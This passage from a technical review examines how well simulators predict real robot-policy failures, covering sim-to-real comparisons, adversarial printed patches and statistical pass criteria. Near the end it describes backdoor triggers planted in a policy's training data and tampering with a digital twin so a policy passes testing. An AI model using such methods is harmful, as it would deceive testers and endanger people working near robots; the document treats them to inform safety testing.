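Every policy struggled most with new objects, both on the real robot and in REALM. In VLA-Arena, moving the objects was always the hardest change, so a developer who relied on its results might collect demonstrations with rearranged objects when the robot needed practice with unfamiliar ones. Visual changes were harder than reworded instructions in SIMPLER, but they were the easiest change on the real robot.

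Among the three simulators, those that ranked policies more accurately also matched the policies' real-world weaknesses more closely, but three simulators are too few to establish a general rule.

The sensitivity formula also leaves out how severe a weakness is. Suppose a policy's success rates under four changes are 90%, 88%, 85% and 80% in simulation, and 90%, 74%, 50% and 10% on the robot. Its sensitivities are 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 in both cases, even though the worst change lowers the success rate by 10 percentage points in simulation and 80 on the robot. From the sensitivities alone, a developer would know which condition to work on first, but not that the robot was unfit for use in it.

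### The effect of light fine-tuning

A policy trained on real images may do badly in a simulator just because the simulated images look unfamiliar. The researchers therefore collected a few simulated demonstrations of each task in REALM and briefly fine-tuned the policies on them. The average rank correlation with the real results rose from 0.70 to 0.875, the MMRV fell from 0.030 to 0.015, and the average error in the sensitivities fell from 0.110 to 0.041. However, some policies became worse at stacking cubes.

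Fine-tuning on five demonstrations per task improved several metrics, and ten gave the best agreement between simulation and the real robot. With twenty, the weaknesses found in simulation matched the real ones less well than with no fine-tuning. The researchers think the policies had begun to memorise the simulated tasks and stopped reacting to changes such as a reworded instruction.

They chose ten as the best number by comparing the results with real trials, so the same trials can't show that ten would also suit other policies. Fine-tuning also changes the policy, so developers who test the fine-tuned copy but put the original on the robot have not tested the policy they are using.

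Policies trained entirely in simulation have usually had far more practice in the simulator than the ones given twenty demonstrations. If the researchers' explanation of that result is right, such policies may look less sensitive to changes in the simulator than they will be on the robot.

### Predicting the success rate itself

Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum V2*, compared success rates directly. Their benchmark has 28 simulated tasks, five of which they rebuilt with a real arm. They tested one policy, ACT, a much smaller model than most VLAs with no general pretraining. It attempted each task 20 times under normal conditions and 20 times under each of six changes, including coloured light and a different table colour. Across the 35 combinations of task and condition, the best-fitting line, in percentages, was

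simulated success = 0.86 × real success + 15.1

On average, the simulator overestimates success at every real success rate. For example, a real rate of 50% corresponds to about 58% in simulation. The points are widely scattered around the fitted line, which explains 49% of the variation (R² = 0.49).

A developer needs to predict in the other direction, from simulation to the robot, and cannot do this by inverting the equation. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slopes of the two prediction lines multiply to R², so the slope for predicting real success is the R² of 0.49 divided by the original slope of 0.86, or about 0.57. If one condition scores 10 points higher than another in simulation, the average difference on the robot is less than 6 points.

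The simulator predicted relative robustness better. This is the success rate under a change divided by the normal success rate. The simulated and real values differed by an average of 12.3 percentage points. If ACT kept 80% of its normal success under coloured light in simulation, a typical result on the robot would be around 68% or 92%. This is accurate enough to distinguish a harmless change from a disastrous one, but not to set a precise limit.

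One of the six changes removed the written instruction. Morgan and colleagues suspect that ACT ignores its instructions, since changing them made almost no difference in the simulated tests, so agreement between simulation and hardware on that condition is weak evidence that the simulator is accurate. For the hardware tests, they trained ACT from scratch with 60 demonstrations per task instead of the 100 used for the benchmark, so the comparison appears to involve two networks of the same design rather than one policy moved from simulation to a robot.

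*MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay et al., 2026) reports much closer agreement between simulated and real success, with a Pearson correlation of 0.96 and a Spearman correlation of 0.98. MolmoSpaces contains more than 230,000 simulated indoor scenes, and its benchmark has eight kinds of task, such as picking up objects and opening doors. The main result may concern only picking up objects, because the R² reported for that task is about 0.92, which is the square of 0.96. The paper also mentions PolaRiS, an earlier project that built digital twins from videos of real scenes and found a strong correlation in tabletop tasks.

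The policies in the MolmoSpaces benchmark range from older modular systems to several generations of VLAs. When some policies rarely succeed and others usually do, a simulator's success rates can be off by 10 percentage points and still correlate very highly with real ones. The same errors could put policies that all succeed between 80% and 90% of the time in the wrong order. Developers choosing between two recent versions of their own policy are usually comparing similar success rates, so a correlation of 0.96 across a wider group is little evidence that the simulator will rank their versions correctly.

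### Large errors in both directions

Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025), in *AutoEval*, give the clearest warning against relying on a simulator because it did well in an earlier study. They ran six policies in SIMPLER and on a real WidowX arm, one of the two robots for which SIMPLER was built, with 50 rollouts per task. These are some of the results, with people supervising the real trials:

| Task | Policy | SIMPLER | Real robot |
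|---|---|---|---|
| Put eggplant in sink | Open π0 | 6 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
| Put eggplant in basket | Open π0 | 45 of 50 | 7 of 50 |
| Put eggplant in basket | MiniVLA | 10 of 50 | 38 of 50 |
| Close drawer | OpenVLA | 2 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Close drawer | SuSIE | 41 of 50 | 13 of 50 |
| Open drawer | OpenVLA | 32 of 50 | 40 of 50 |

Open π0, an open-source reproduction of π0, succeeded on the sink task 12% of the time in simulation and 94% on the robot, so a gate based on SIMPLER would have rejected a policy that worked. On the basket task, it succeeded 90% of the time in simulation and 14% on the robot, so the gate would have passed a policy that usually failed. Chance can't explain differences this large over 50 rollouts. Adding or subtracting a fixed amount from the simulated success rate wouldn't correct them, because the rate was too low on one task and too high on the other, with the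 same policy in the same scene.

The usual metrics would barely reflect the error on the sink task. The other five policies never succeeded at it on the robot, and none succeeded more than three times in simulation, so Open π0 ranked first in both. The published counts give an MMRV of zero and a Pearson correlation of about 0.85. On the basket task, SIMPLER ranked Open π0 above MiniVLA, although MiniVLA scored 62 points higher on the robot, and the MMRV is about 0.22 and the Pearson correlation 0.13.

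Zhou and colleagues suggest that the remaining differences between simulation and reality affect some policies more than others, but they don't trace the cause. The basket task was already part of SIMPLER, but they built the drawer scene themselves by following the SIMPLER instructions, so some of that scene's errors may come from how they built it.

AutoEval is a system for testing robot policies on real hardware with little human help. One trained model judges whether the robot succeeded, and a separate policy puts the objects back. A robot ran about 850 rollouts in 24 hours and needed human help three times. The results had an average Pearson correlation of 0.942 with trials run by people, and agreed with them more closely than SIMPLER's simulated results did. AutoEval doesn't yet vary the lighting or camera angle, so it can't replace simulated tests of those conditions.

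Real trials aren't perfectly consistent either. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the same 50-trial test nine times in a row, the success rate stayed within about 10 percentage points for the first seven, then fell as the motors overheated. A developer who compares a simulator with an overheated robot could mistake the effect of the heat for an error in the simulator.

### Agreement depends on the policy too

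SIMPLER had an average Pearson correlation of 0.924 with real results in its first study and 0.40 in the three-simulator comparison. The policies, robots and tasks all differed between the two studies, so these figures alone don't show that the policies caused the drop. The drawer results are better evidence that SIMPLER's accuracy depends on the policy, because with the same scene, task and robot, it underestimated OpenVLA by 88 points and overestimated SuSIE by 56.

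How well a simulator agrees with the real robot therefore depends on both the simulator and the family of policies being tested. Two policies can rely on different parts of an image, so an unrealistic shadow may make one fail without affecting the other. If the developers at Haneda showed that their twin predicted one policy's failures, they would need to check again after replacing that policy's vision model, even if the twin had not changed.

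The policy's training history matters for the same reason. The policies in SIMPLER were trained on data from real robots, so simulated images were unfamiliar to them, and a capable policy could score poorly in simulation. If a policy is trained in simulation, real images are the unfamiliar ones, and a good simulated score is more likely to overstate its performance on hardware. Paired trials, in simulation and on hardware, of earlier versions of the same policy trained in the same way would be more informative than a high correlation from other studies of robot arms on tabletop tasks. The trials would also have to include the conditions that matter at the airport, since none of these studies tested adversarial patches or a walking robot.

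## Which failures carry over to the real robot, and which does simulation miss?

A simulator can predict a robot's average success rate well and still get individual failures wrong. To find out how often this happens, a tester has to try the same disturbances in simulation and on the real robot, then compare the results case by case. The cases must include some that the simulated robot handled well. Otherwise the tester can't find missed failures, which occur on the real robot but not in simulation.

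*Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta, 2026) makes this comparison with a LeoRover, a small wheeled robot that follows a track marked with coloured tape. A neural network turns each image from the robot's front camera into a forward speed and a turning speed. This network is far simpler than a VLA and takes no instructions, but it works in a closed loop.

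### Searching for noise that misleads the rover

The researchers looked for small areas of image noise that would make the rover steer wrongly. Each perturbation adds random noise to the pixels inside up to ten circles, which have radii of 3 to 10 pixels and together cover less than 10% of the image.

Noise tuned to one image may have no effect on another, so the search needed a varied set of images. The researchers grouped 16,048 training images by appearance and by how the rover was moving at the time, then took one image from each of the 51 groups. They included movement because similar views can require different steering.

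They then used integrated gradients to find which parts of the image influence the steering most. This method brightens a black image step by step into the real one and adds up how strongly each pixel affects the network's output at each step. They added the results for all 51 images to get a single map of influential areas.

The search changes one thing at a time by adding, removing, moving or resizing a circle, and the map makes it more likely to place circles in influential areas. It scores each perturbation on the number of pixels it alters and on the average change it causes in the steering command ω:

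change in steering = (1/51) Σ |ω(image with noise) − ω(image)|

The program discards a perturbation if another one is at least as good on both scores and better on one. It keeps up to 20 of the rest. A search of 1,000 rounds took about 1.6 hours on a laptop. The researchers ran 30 searches, which produced 600 perturbations.

The rover may correct a change in steering at the next image, so the researchers ran every perturbation in the Gazebo simulator and counted a failure only when the rover strayed too far from the centre of the road. In the median search, 70% of the perturbations caused a failure. The figure was 57.5% without the map of influential areas, and 50% when the search also used only one image at a time.

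### Sixty perturbations on the real rover

Every physical run required someone to set up the rover, monitor its battery and put it back afterwards, so Sohail and colleagues tested only 60 of the 600 perturbations. They chose 30 that had caused failures in simulation and 30 that had not. The failures ranged from quick to slow, and the passes ranged from few altered pixels to many. They ran each perturbation once on the real rover and compared that result with each of two simulated runs, which gave 120 comparisons:

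| | Real rover failed | Real rover stayed on track | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated rover failed | 58 | 3 | 61 |
| Simulated rover stayed on track | 28 | 31 | 59 |
| Total | 86 | 34 | 120 |

The real rover failed in 58 of the 61 comparisons with a simulated failure (95%) and in 28 of the 59 with a simulated pass (47%). Based on these figures, a developer could start work on a simulated failure without first reproducing it on hardware, but couldn't rely on a simulated pass as clearance to proceed.

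The simulator also partly predicted how serious a failure would be. Perturbations that drove the simulated rover off the track sooner tended to drive the real one off sooner too, with a correlation of 0.617 between the two times.

The table makes the evidence look larger than it is, because it counts every physical run twice. There were 60 physical runs, and 43 of them failed. The simulated passes come from about 30 perturbations, so the true share of missed failures could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 66%. The double counting also appears to affect the correlation. The reported p-value of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ is what 58 separate pairs would give, but Sohail and colleagues say that 27 perturbations failed both in simulation and on the real robot. With 27 pairs, the p-value would be about 0.0006, so chance would still be an unlikely explanation.

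More runs in the same simulator would have helped only a little to find the missed failures. With two simulated runs each, the 27 perturbations can account for only 54 of the 58 matching failures. Presumably these 27 made the simulated rover fail in both runs, and four others made it fail in one. That leaves 12 perturbations that made the real rover fail but never the simulated one. If the researchers had counted a perturbation as dangerous when either simulated run failed, they would have caught 31 of the 43 real failures, or 72% instead of 67%. Of the perturbations that caused no failure in either simulated run, about 45% would still have made the real rover fail.

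### Why the share of failures caught depends on the sample

Sohail and colleagues report a recall of 0.67, which means that the simulator caught 67% of the real failures (58 of 86). This number depends on their decision to choose half the perturbations from simulated failures and half from simulated passes. Suppose a share f of all perturbations fails in simulation, a share p of those failures is real, and a share m of the simulated passes fails on the real rover. Then

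recall = f × p / [f × p + (1 − f) × m]

Here p is 0.95 and m is 0.47. With f at 0.5, the recall is about 0.67. But in the median search, 70% of the perturbations failed in simulation. With f at 0.7, the recall is

0.7 × 0.95 / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.47) ≈ 0.82

If the researchers had tested all 600 perturbations on the rover, the simulator would probably have caught about 82% of the real failures (its recall). If only 10% of the perturbations had failed in simulation, and p and m had stayed the same, recall would have been 18%. A developer therefore can't apply one study's recall to a different set of tests.

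The more useful number for deciding whether to approve a policy is m, because it is the risk that remains after a simulated pass. But m also depends on how the testers chose the conditions. These perturbations came from a search for noise that disrupts steering, so 47% is not the chance that a policy will fail at an airport after passing tests under ordinary conditions.

### Other explanations for the missed failures

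Sohail and colleagues suggest that the simulator missed failures because it didn't reproduce the real sensor noise, friction, lighting, camera behaviour or motion of the rover, but they didn't test these explanations. The tracks also differed in shape, as the simulated one was a large oval with long straights and the real one was U-shaped, with tighter turns and shorter straights. On a tight track the rover spends more time near the edge, so a steering error that was harmless on the oval could take it over the line.

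The researchers used different track shapes to see whether the perturbations worked on more than one track. They use the difference to explain why the real rover usually failed sooner, but it could also explain some of the 28 missed failures. Running the same perturbations on a simulated copy of the U-shaped track would show how many of the misses remain.

The definition of failure differed too. In simulation, the rover failed when its centre was too far from the centre of the road. On the real track, it failed only when both front wheels crossed the line and the camera lost sight of it. Some of the disagreements may be cases that only one definition counts as a failure.

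Each perturbation was run only once on the physical rover, so nobody can tell whether it causes a failure every time or only occasionally. To rule out a faulty robot, the researchers had the rover complete two laps without noise after every recharge or reconnection before they continued testing. But they don't report how often it would leave the tight track over many noise-free laps, and they didn't test randomly placed noise on the real rover. Some of the 43 failures might therefore have happened with any noise of that size, or with none.

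The perturbations also differ from a patch on a container door. The noise circles stay in the same place in every image, like dirt on the lens, while a patch changes size and position as the robot moves. Sohail and colleagues don't explain how they applied the noise on the real rover, but they describe their method as a search in the camera's input, so software probably added the noise after the camera took each picture. If so, ink, light on the paper and the camera's exposure couldn't weaken it. The 95% figure would then apply to digitally added noise, and a smaller share of printed patches might carry over.

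The results come from one rover with one network. The study also doesn't break down the physical results by number of altered pixels, so a tester can't use it to guess which simulated passes are most likely to be wrong.

### A car test with the opposite pattern

In an older experiment, simulated passes predicted real results much more reliably than simulated failures did. For *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues built a digital twin of part of GoMentum Station, a vehicle test site in California. They simulated a self-driving car turning right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed the road. The program varied how long the pedestrian waited before crossing, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they hesitated. The researchers then repeated selected cases at the real site with the car and a pedestrian dummy.

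Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, including one in which the car hit the dummy. Of the cases that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track. For the rover, the figures were 95% and 53%.

The simulators may be less different than these numbers suggest, because the numbers also depend on how common real failures are. The rover failed in 72% of its physical runs, since the researchers had chosen noise that was meant to disrupt it. Suppose a tester had instead tried 1,000 conditions, of which only 200 cause real failures. Suppose also that the simulator catches 67% of real failures and raises a false alarm for 9% of safe conditions, as in the rover test:

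| | Real failure | Safe in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated failure | 135 | 71 |
| Simulated pass | 65 | 729 |

In this example, 66% of the simulated failures are real and 92% of the simulated passes are safe, which is close to what Fremont and colleagues found. A simulator with the rover test's error rates could therefore have produced the car results. The two simulators may still have differed in accuracy, especially since the rover's error rates depend on how the researchers chose the sample. A high share of correct passes can be misleading, because the simulator in this example still misses 65 of the 200 dangerous conditions.

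The percentages in the car study may also come from very few cases, since 62.5% could be 5 out of 8 and 93.3% could be 14 out of 15. But the simulated and real junctions had the same layout, so the main doubt about the rover study doesn't apply here.

Fremont and colleagues also calculated a safety margin for each simulated run. A positive margin meant the run was safe, and a larger one meant more would have to change before it became unsafe. Testers could use such a margin to decide which simulated passes to repeat on hardware. If the robot stayed 2 cm beyond the required distance from a handler in one run and a metre beyond it in another, it makes sense to repeat the first, because a small error in the simulator could have hidden a failure.

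### Printed patches on real robot arms

The rover and car tests did not use printed patterns. Researchers have tried printed patches on real robot arms, but some of these trials were little more than demonstrations. Lu and colleagues tried three tasks three times each, and the robot failed every time, wherever they put the patch. Han and colleagues showed a printed patch to a Franka arm while it was putting bread in a basket. The arm moved to a position that the attack had selected and stayed there. It resumed the task when they removed the patch and stopped again when they put it back. Coincidence is therefore unlikely, but proving that the pattern mattered would require showing the arm an ordinary picture of the same size. Liu and colleagues say that their printed patches also disrupted a real robot, but they leave the details to a supplement.

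Wang and colleagues also report that their patches significantly reduced success in experiments with real robots. *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports 100 trials per condition on a PiPER arm. Average success across three tabletop tasks fell from 72% without a patch to 23% with a printed one, a drop too large to be explained by chance.

A printed patch can also make a robot do the wrong task instead of failing. In *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026), researchers told an SO-101 arm to pick up a toy bee and put a patch on the wall that was meant to make it pick up a watch. The arm took the watch in 8 of 15 trials, compared with 4 of 15 for an older attack at the same spot. Without a patch, it picked up the bee in all 15 trials, so it probably wasn't just confusing the two objects.

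The newer attack repeatedly updates its search with the positions a misled robot gets into. The researchers think this explains its better result on the real arm. That is plausible, but 15 trials are too few to establish it, because two equally effective attacks would differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time. The attack's location is more worrying than its exact success rate, because an attacker at an airport may find it easier to put a poster on a wall than to touch the container the robot will push.

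These trials show that printed patches can work on real robots, but they don't measure how often simulation misses a dangerous patch. To measure that, researchers would also have to print patches that failed to mislead the simulated robot and try them on the real one. People who develop attacks have little reason to run these tests, since they want to show that their best patch works. The rover study is more useful here because half of its physical runs used perturbations that had been harmless in simulation.

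### Why a patch may be weaker outside the simulator

Lu and colleagues give two reasons attacks should be harder on real robots. Real scenes contain more clutter, noise, motion blur and distortion, so a single adversarial pattern has to work across a wider range of images. A real robot also smooths its movements and has some mechanical redundancy, both of which can partly compensate for bad commands.

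Lu and colleagues give these reasons for why their attacks did less damage in the results they label "physical". Those results came from a simulator, with patches optimised on images of real robots, so the mechanics of a real robot can't explain the weaker attacks, though the wider range of images might.

Smoothing could still matter on hardware. A robot that averages its commands over several images will barely react to a pattern that misleads it in only one of them, but averaging gives much less protection against a pattern that pushes the robot in the same direction every time. To see whether smoothing hides a perception fault, a tester can record the policy's commands before and after smoothing.

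### What robot engineers still test on hardware

The Swiss company ANYbotics makes ANYmal, a four-legged robot that inspects industrial sites. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues, 2025) adapts a search program to find difficult situations for ANYmal. The program moves, resizes and rotates obstacles in simulation to bring the robot as close to them as possible.

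Researchers generated 429 tests for one experimental navigation program. The simulated robot reached its goal in 40.3% of them, and in 42.2% a safety function stopped it because it was about to hit something. A second navigation program succeeded in 71.2% of the same tests and in 68.3% of 422 new tests aimed at it.

ANYbotics then used the search program for six months, and eight of its engineers answered a survey. Half were not concerned about the gap between simulation and reality, and half were only slightly concerned. One said the search program had already produced every failure they had seen. Yet during field tests of the current navigation software, engineers found two new types of failure and asked for simulated tests that would reproduce them. The survey measured the engineers' confidence, and the company kept its detailed results private, so readers can't tell how many failures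 the simulator missed.

Khatiri and colleagues explain why this confidence may be reasonable for navigation. The simulator models the robot's body accurately, other software processes the sensor data before the navigation program uses it, and a reliable walking controller carries out the planned movements. A fault such as misjudging a narrow gap can therefore appear in the simulator much as it would on the robot. The engineers worried more about sensor noise, moving obstacles and the simple shapes of simulated objects, since industrial equipment is rarely a perfect box or cylinder.

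The researchers therefore recommend using simulation to search widely for navigation faults and saving physical tests for situations where perception may get worse. This makes sense for a robot like ANYmal, but a VLA has no separate navigation program that a tester can check on processed data. By the same reasoning, physical tests would have to cover much more of what a VLA does.

### What a pass cannot rule out

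If a container-pushing robot completes 10,000 simulated rollouts without a failure, the tester can be about 95% confident that its failure rate in that simulator, under the tested conditions, is below 3 in 10,000. The real failure rate could still be much higher if the simulator leaves out something important, such as the way rain scatters light. More rollouts would reduce the statistical uncertainty but wouldn't reveal failures caused by effects the simulator omits.

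A pass also can't rule out attacks nobody has invented yet. Liu and colleagues tested the policy LaWAM with several attacks in the same simulated tasks. Its average success rate was 81% with the UPA-RFAS patch, a method from 2025, but only 36.75% with the stronger of their two new patches. LaWAM would have passed a gate that tested only the older patch and required 80% success.

This comparison may favour the new patches, because Liu and colleagues adapted the older method to their own setup. But another attack from 2026, DRIFT, also reduced LaWAM's success to 56%. A third method from 2026, TAPDreamer, left it at 88.5%, so newer attacks aren't always stronger. A tester should therefore keep the old attacks when adding new ones, and repeat the test each time.

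Tests in simulation and on hardware can both miss backdoor attacks, in which someone plants a hidden trigger during training. Wang and colleagues describe these attacks as a persistent threat to VLAs. An attacker who can alter the training data might teach the policy to behave normally unless it sees, say, a yellow tag on a container. If no test includes the tag, the policy can pass on the real robot and in any simulator, however accurate.

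A search for adversarial patches might find a backdoor trigger by accident, especially if the trigger is a small pattern and the tester has access to the model's internals. The search is less likely to find a trigger that is a certain phrase in the instruction or two ordinary objects placed side by side. Developers who start from a model that someone else trained may also inherit a trigger.

Someone could also tamper with the digital twin rather than the policy. For example, they could make the handlers' vests brighter in the twin than at the airport. A policy that overlooks dull vests would then pass, and the recorded images and success rates would look normal. A second simulator wouldn't reveal the change if it loaded the same altered scene. To find it, the tester would have to compare the twin with new photographs of the workplace, taken and stored by someone who can't edit the twin.

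## What should a policy have to pass before transfer?

A policy can pass in simulation and still have many hidden problems, so "passed simulation testing" means little on its own. The criteria for transfer must specify what the policy is tested against and how much failure is allowed. The developers and the operator should agree on these criteria before anyone sees the results, or they may adjust a limit to fit a policy they already want to use.

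Kim writes that robotics has no established equivalent of the pass-or-fail checks that software must clear before release, and proposes one for robot arms. A policy must meet all five of its conditions. The arm must grasp the object in at least 92% of runs, drop it in at most 3%, and never collide with anything else. Compared with a baseline, the average run may take at most 1.1 times as long, and missed grasps may be at most 1.2 times as common. Kim also combines several measures into a score out of 100, but a fast run could make up for a collision in that score, so separate limits are safer.

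Kim's limits don't depend on the number of runs, so ten runs without a collision meet the condition as well as 10,000 do. If a tester ran each of Kim's 68 scenes once, a policy with a true success rate of 90% would have about a 31% chance of reaching the required 92%.

### The parts of a gate

A transfer test starts by defining the robot's operating conditions, including the places, weather, light, speeds and objects it will work with, and how often each occurs. The failure rate depends on which runs are counted, and without this definition nobody can tell whether a failure on a wet night counts against the policy or falls outside its intended use.

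Attacks need a separate list. For example, the developers might assume an attacker who can stick a printed pattern on a container but can't touch the robot or its software. The operator can also use the list to see what nobody tested, such as an infrared lamp or a hidden trigger planted during training.

The gate should then fix how hard testers search for each attack, since a policy can look robust just because they stopped early. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) compares ways of tuning attacks on agents trained by reinforcement learning. Random searches that tried 7, 14, 28 or 56 settings never found a stronger attack than a full grid search, but came closer as the number of settings grew. For patches, the gate should state the attack methods, the positions, and the number of rounds and restarts. Using the same search effort for every version of the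 policy also lets developers compare the versions fairly.

The limit on each type of failure should depend on how severe the harm is. An operator may accept a needless stop in one push out of twenty, but not a blow to a handler. A single success rate counts both simply as failures.

The test also needs a way to judge each run. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour and finds that verdicts that take fewer resources and come earlier and more often tend to be less trustworthy. A check of the final state, like the one in LIBERO, takes almost no computation but would pass a robot that brushed against a handler on the way. A rule that covers the whole run can instead give the margin by which the robot passed or failed. If the robot must stay a metre from the handler, a closest approach of 1.3 metres gives a margin of +0.3, and 0.8 metres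 gives −0.2. A simulator can supply the exact distance, but on a real floor someone has to measure it. Using a trained model to judge runs from camera images is risky in patch tests, because the patch might cause errors in that model too.

Testers should keep some kinds of attack out of training, since a policy can get better at handling the kinds it trained on without getting better at handling new ones. They also need new attacks to replace those the developers have used for retraining.

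Retraining can damage abilities the policy already had. In the comparison of three simulators, a few extra demonstrations made some policies worse at stacking cubes. A policy could also learn to pass every patch test by stopping whenever it sees a bright label, which would be safe but useless at an airport. The gate should therefore include retesting the policy on ordinary tasks after every round of training.

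The last part is a physical spot check. The developers copy the policy to one test robot in a closed hall, with a dummy in place of the handler, and treat success in the simulated tests as permission for this step only. They need to test some situations drawn at random, to measure how far off the simulator is, and some chosen on purpose, including patterns that had no effect in simulation.

Matching success rates can hide different failures, so *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation* (2026) also compares the stages at which runs end:

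disagreement = 100 × ½ Σ |share of simulated runs ending at stage k − share of real runs ending at stage k|

Suppose 60% of runs succeed both in simulation and on hardware, but every simulated failure happens on the way to the container and every real one happens while the robot is braking. The disagreement is 40 out of 100, even though the success rates are the same. The paper counts simulated and real averages as consistent if the 95% interval for their difference includes zero. This test is weak with 20 trials in each setting, because 12 successes in simulation and 16 on hardware would count as consistent.

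### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose a policy fails in a share p of runs, and the tester draws the conditions of each run at random. The chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the same rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a complication, provided they have more than 30 cases. For 300 clean runs, the exact bound is 0.99%, so the tester can claim a failure rate under 1%.

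If the policy fails once, the tester needs 473 runs in total to support "under 1%", and 628 if it fails twice. The tester has to choose the number of runs and the permitted failures in advance. A policy that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of 300 clean runs. If the developers try ten such versions and submit whichever one passes, the chance that at least one will pass is about 40%. Requiring 300 clean runs would also reject some good policies, since one that fails once in 1,000 runs has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300.

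The runs must also be independent. If the tester uses ten lighting set-ups 30 times each, the 300 runs still cover only ten lighting conditions. Passing all ten supports only a failure rate under 26% for untried lighting set-ups.

Even a correct bound applies only to the mix of simulated conditions in the sample. If wet nights make up 2% of the mix, about six of the 300 runs will be on wet nights. Six runs without a failure support only an upper bound of 39% on the wet-night failure rate, so a policy could pass overall and still fail in a third of wet-night runs.

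A failure-rate bound from simulation needs a further allowance before it applies to the real robot. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) derives how confidence in such bounds changes when simulation and reality differ, and how to adjust the bounds for a difference of a given size, which the tester has to supply. If the real failure rate could be up to 5 percentage points higher than the simulated one, 300 simulated runs without a failure support only a bound of 6% on the real rate, and more simulated runs could not bring that bound below 5%.

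### Why an attack search gives no failure rate

The 3/n rule doesn't apply to a search for adversarial inputs, because the search program chooses each pattern based on earlier results and the patterns aren't a random sample of what the robot will meet at work. If the program tries 300 patterns and none misleads the robot, the result shows only that these methods, with this much effort, found no failure. If 200 had misled it, that wouldn't mean the robot would fail two-thirds of the time at work.

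*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) separates the tasks of finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure, and says that the probability is important for acceptance and certification. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) points out that searches for failures tend to converge on a single one, so a count of the failures found can mislead. For example, 200 successful patterns may all exploit the same fault. The number of rounds before the first failure is more informative because it roughly indicates the effort an attacker would need.

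Testers can concentrate on difficult natural conditions and still estimate a failure rate if they weight the results, a method called importance sampling:

failure rate = (1/N) Σ wᵢfᵢ

Here N is the number of runs, and fᵢ is 1 if run i failed and 0 otherwise. The weight wᵢ is how often the run's conditions occur in real use, divided by how often they occur in the test. Suppose low sun occurs in 2% of real pushes, but the tester uses it in half of 1,000 simulated runs. The robot fails in 50 of the low-sun runs and one of the others, so its raw failure rate is 5.1%. Each low-sun failure gets a weight of 0.04 and the other failure gets 1.96, so the estimated failure rate in real use is about 0.4%.

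Importance sampling can save a lot of testing when failures are rare. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports that a policy for the four-legged Go2 robot failed about 3.6 times in 10,000 runs. At that rate, ordinary random sampling would take about 2,800 runs on average to produce one failure and 280,000 to produce a hundred. But importance sampling weights require a known frequency for each condition, which attacks don't have. A test for transfer therefore needs a failure rate for natural conditions and a separate result for attacks, reported with the effort spent on them.

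### Correcting the simulator with a few real trials

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, developed SureSim, a method that estimates real performance from a simulator known to be inaccurate. The tester first draws many situations at random from those the robot will face, builds a simulated copy of each, and runs the policy in every copy. The tester then randomly picks a few of the same situations and tests the real robot in them, which gives those few both a real and a simulated score.

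The average difference within these pairs shows how much the simulator overestimates or underestimates the policy. The tester adds it to the simulated average:

estimate = average of all n + N simulated scores + average of (real − simulated) over the n pairs

Finally, the tester calculates a confidence interval. SureSim's method for this is valid for any number of trials if the scores have fixed limits, such as 0 and 1, and it accounts for the uncertainty from having so few pairs.

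In one experiment, a robot arm had learned to put a tomato on a plate, and researchers tested it with many other objects. They scored each attempt from 0 for no grasp to 1 for completing the task, with partial credit in between. Across 60 pairs of simulated and real trials, the average score was 0.188 in simulation and 0.246 on the robot, so the simulated score was 0.058 too low. The average over all 760 simulated situations was about 0.175, and adding 0.058 gives a corrected estimate of 0.233. The 90% confidence interval was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 from the real trials alone. The researchers estimate that using simulation reduced the number of real trials needed for an interval this narrow by over 25% in this experiment and over 20% in another with π0.

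The saving is useful but modest. The 60 pairs in the first experiment required 300 attempts by the real arm, because each real score was an average over five starting positions.

Adding simulated runs may also bring no benefit. When π0 started from three easy positions, its real and simulated scores had a correlation of −0.05, and SureSim did no better than real trials alone. The method helps only if the differences between real and simulated scores vary less than the real scores. From the easy positions, the differences had a variance of 0.029, compared with 0.014 for the real scores. A developer can check this with a small batch of paired real and simulated trials before doing thousands of simulated runs.

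SureSim also assumes that the extra simulated situations come from the same source as the pairs, but in these experiments the extra objects came from a different collection. In the main π0 test, the average simulated score was 0.82 for the paired objects and 0.77 for the extra ones, so the extra objects may have been slightly harder, which would bias the estimate. Hand-picking the most worrying situations for the real trials would also bias the correction, so the tester has to leave those trials out of the calculation.

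SureSim estimates an average, so it is better suited to checking a limit on ordinary performance than a limit on rare injuries. If a robot struck a handler once in every 1,000 pushes, 60 real trials would very likely show no strikes.

The method in Chen and Weng's *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) doesn't need matched pairs and can use several simulators at once. For every possible value of the real average, it starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against that value before each real trial. The simulators help set the size of each bet, but only the real results determine whether it wins. If the money grows twentyfold, the method rules that value out, and the remaining values form the 95% interval. Simulators that predict the real results well get more influence over later bets. The interval is still valid when the simulators are bad, but it is wider.

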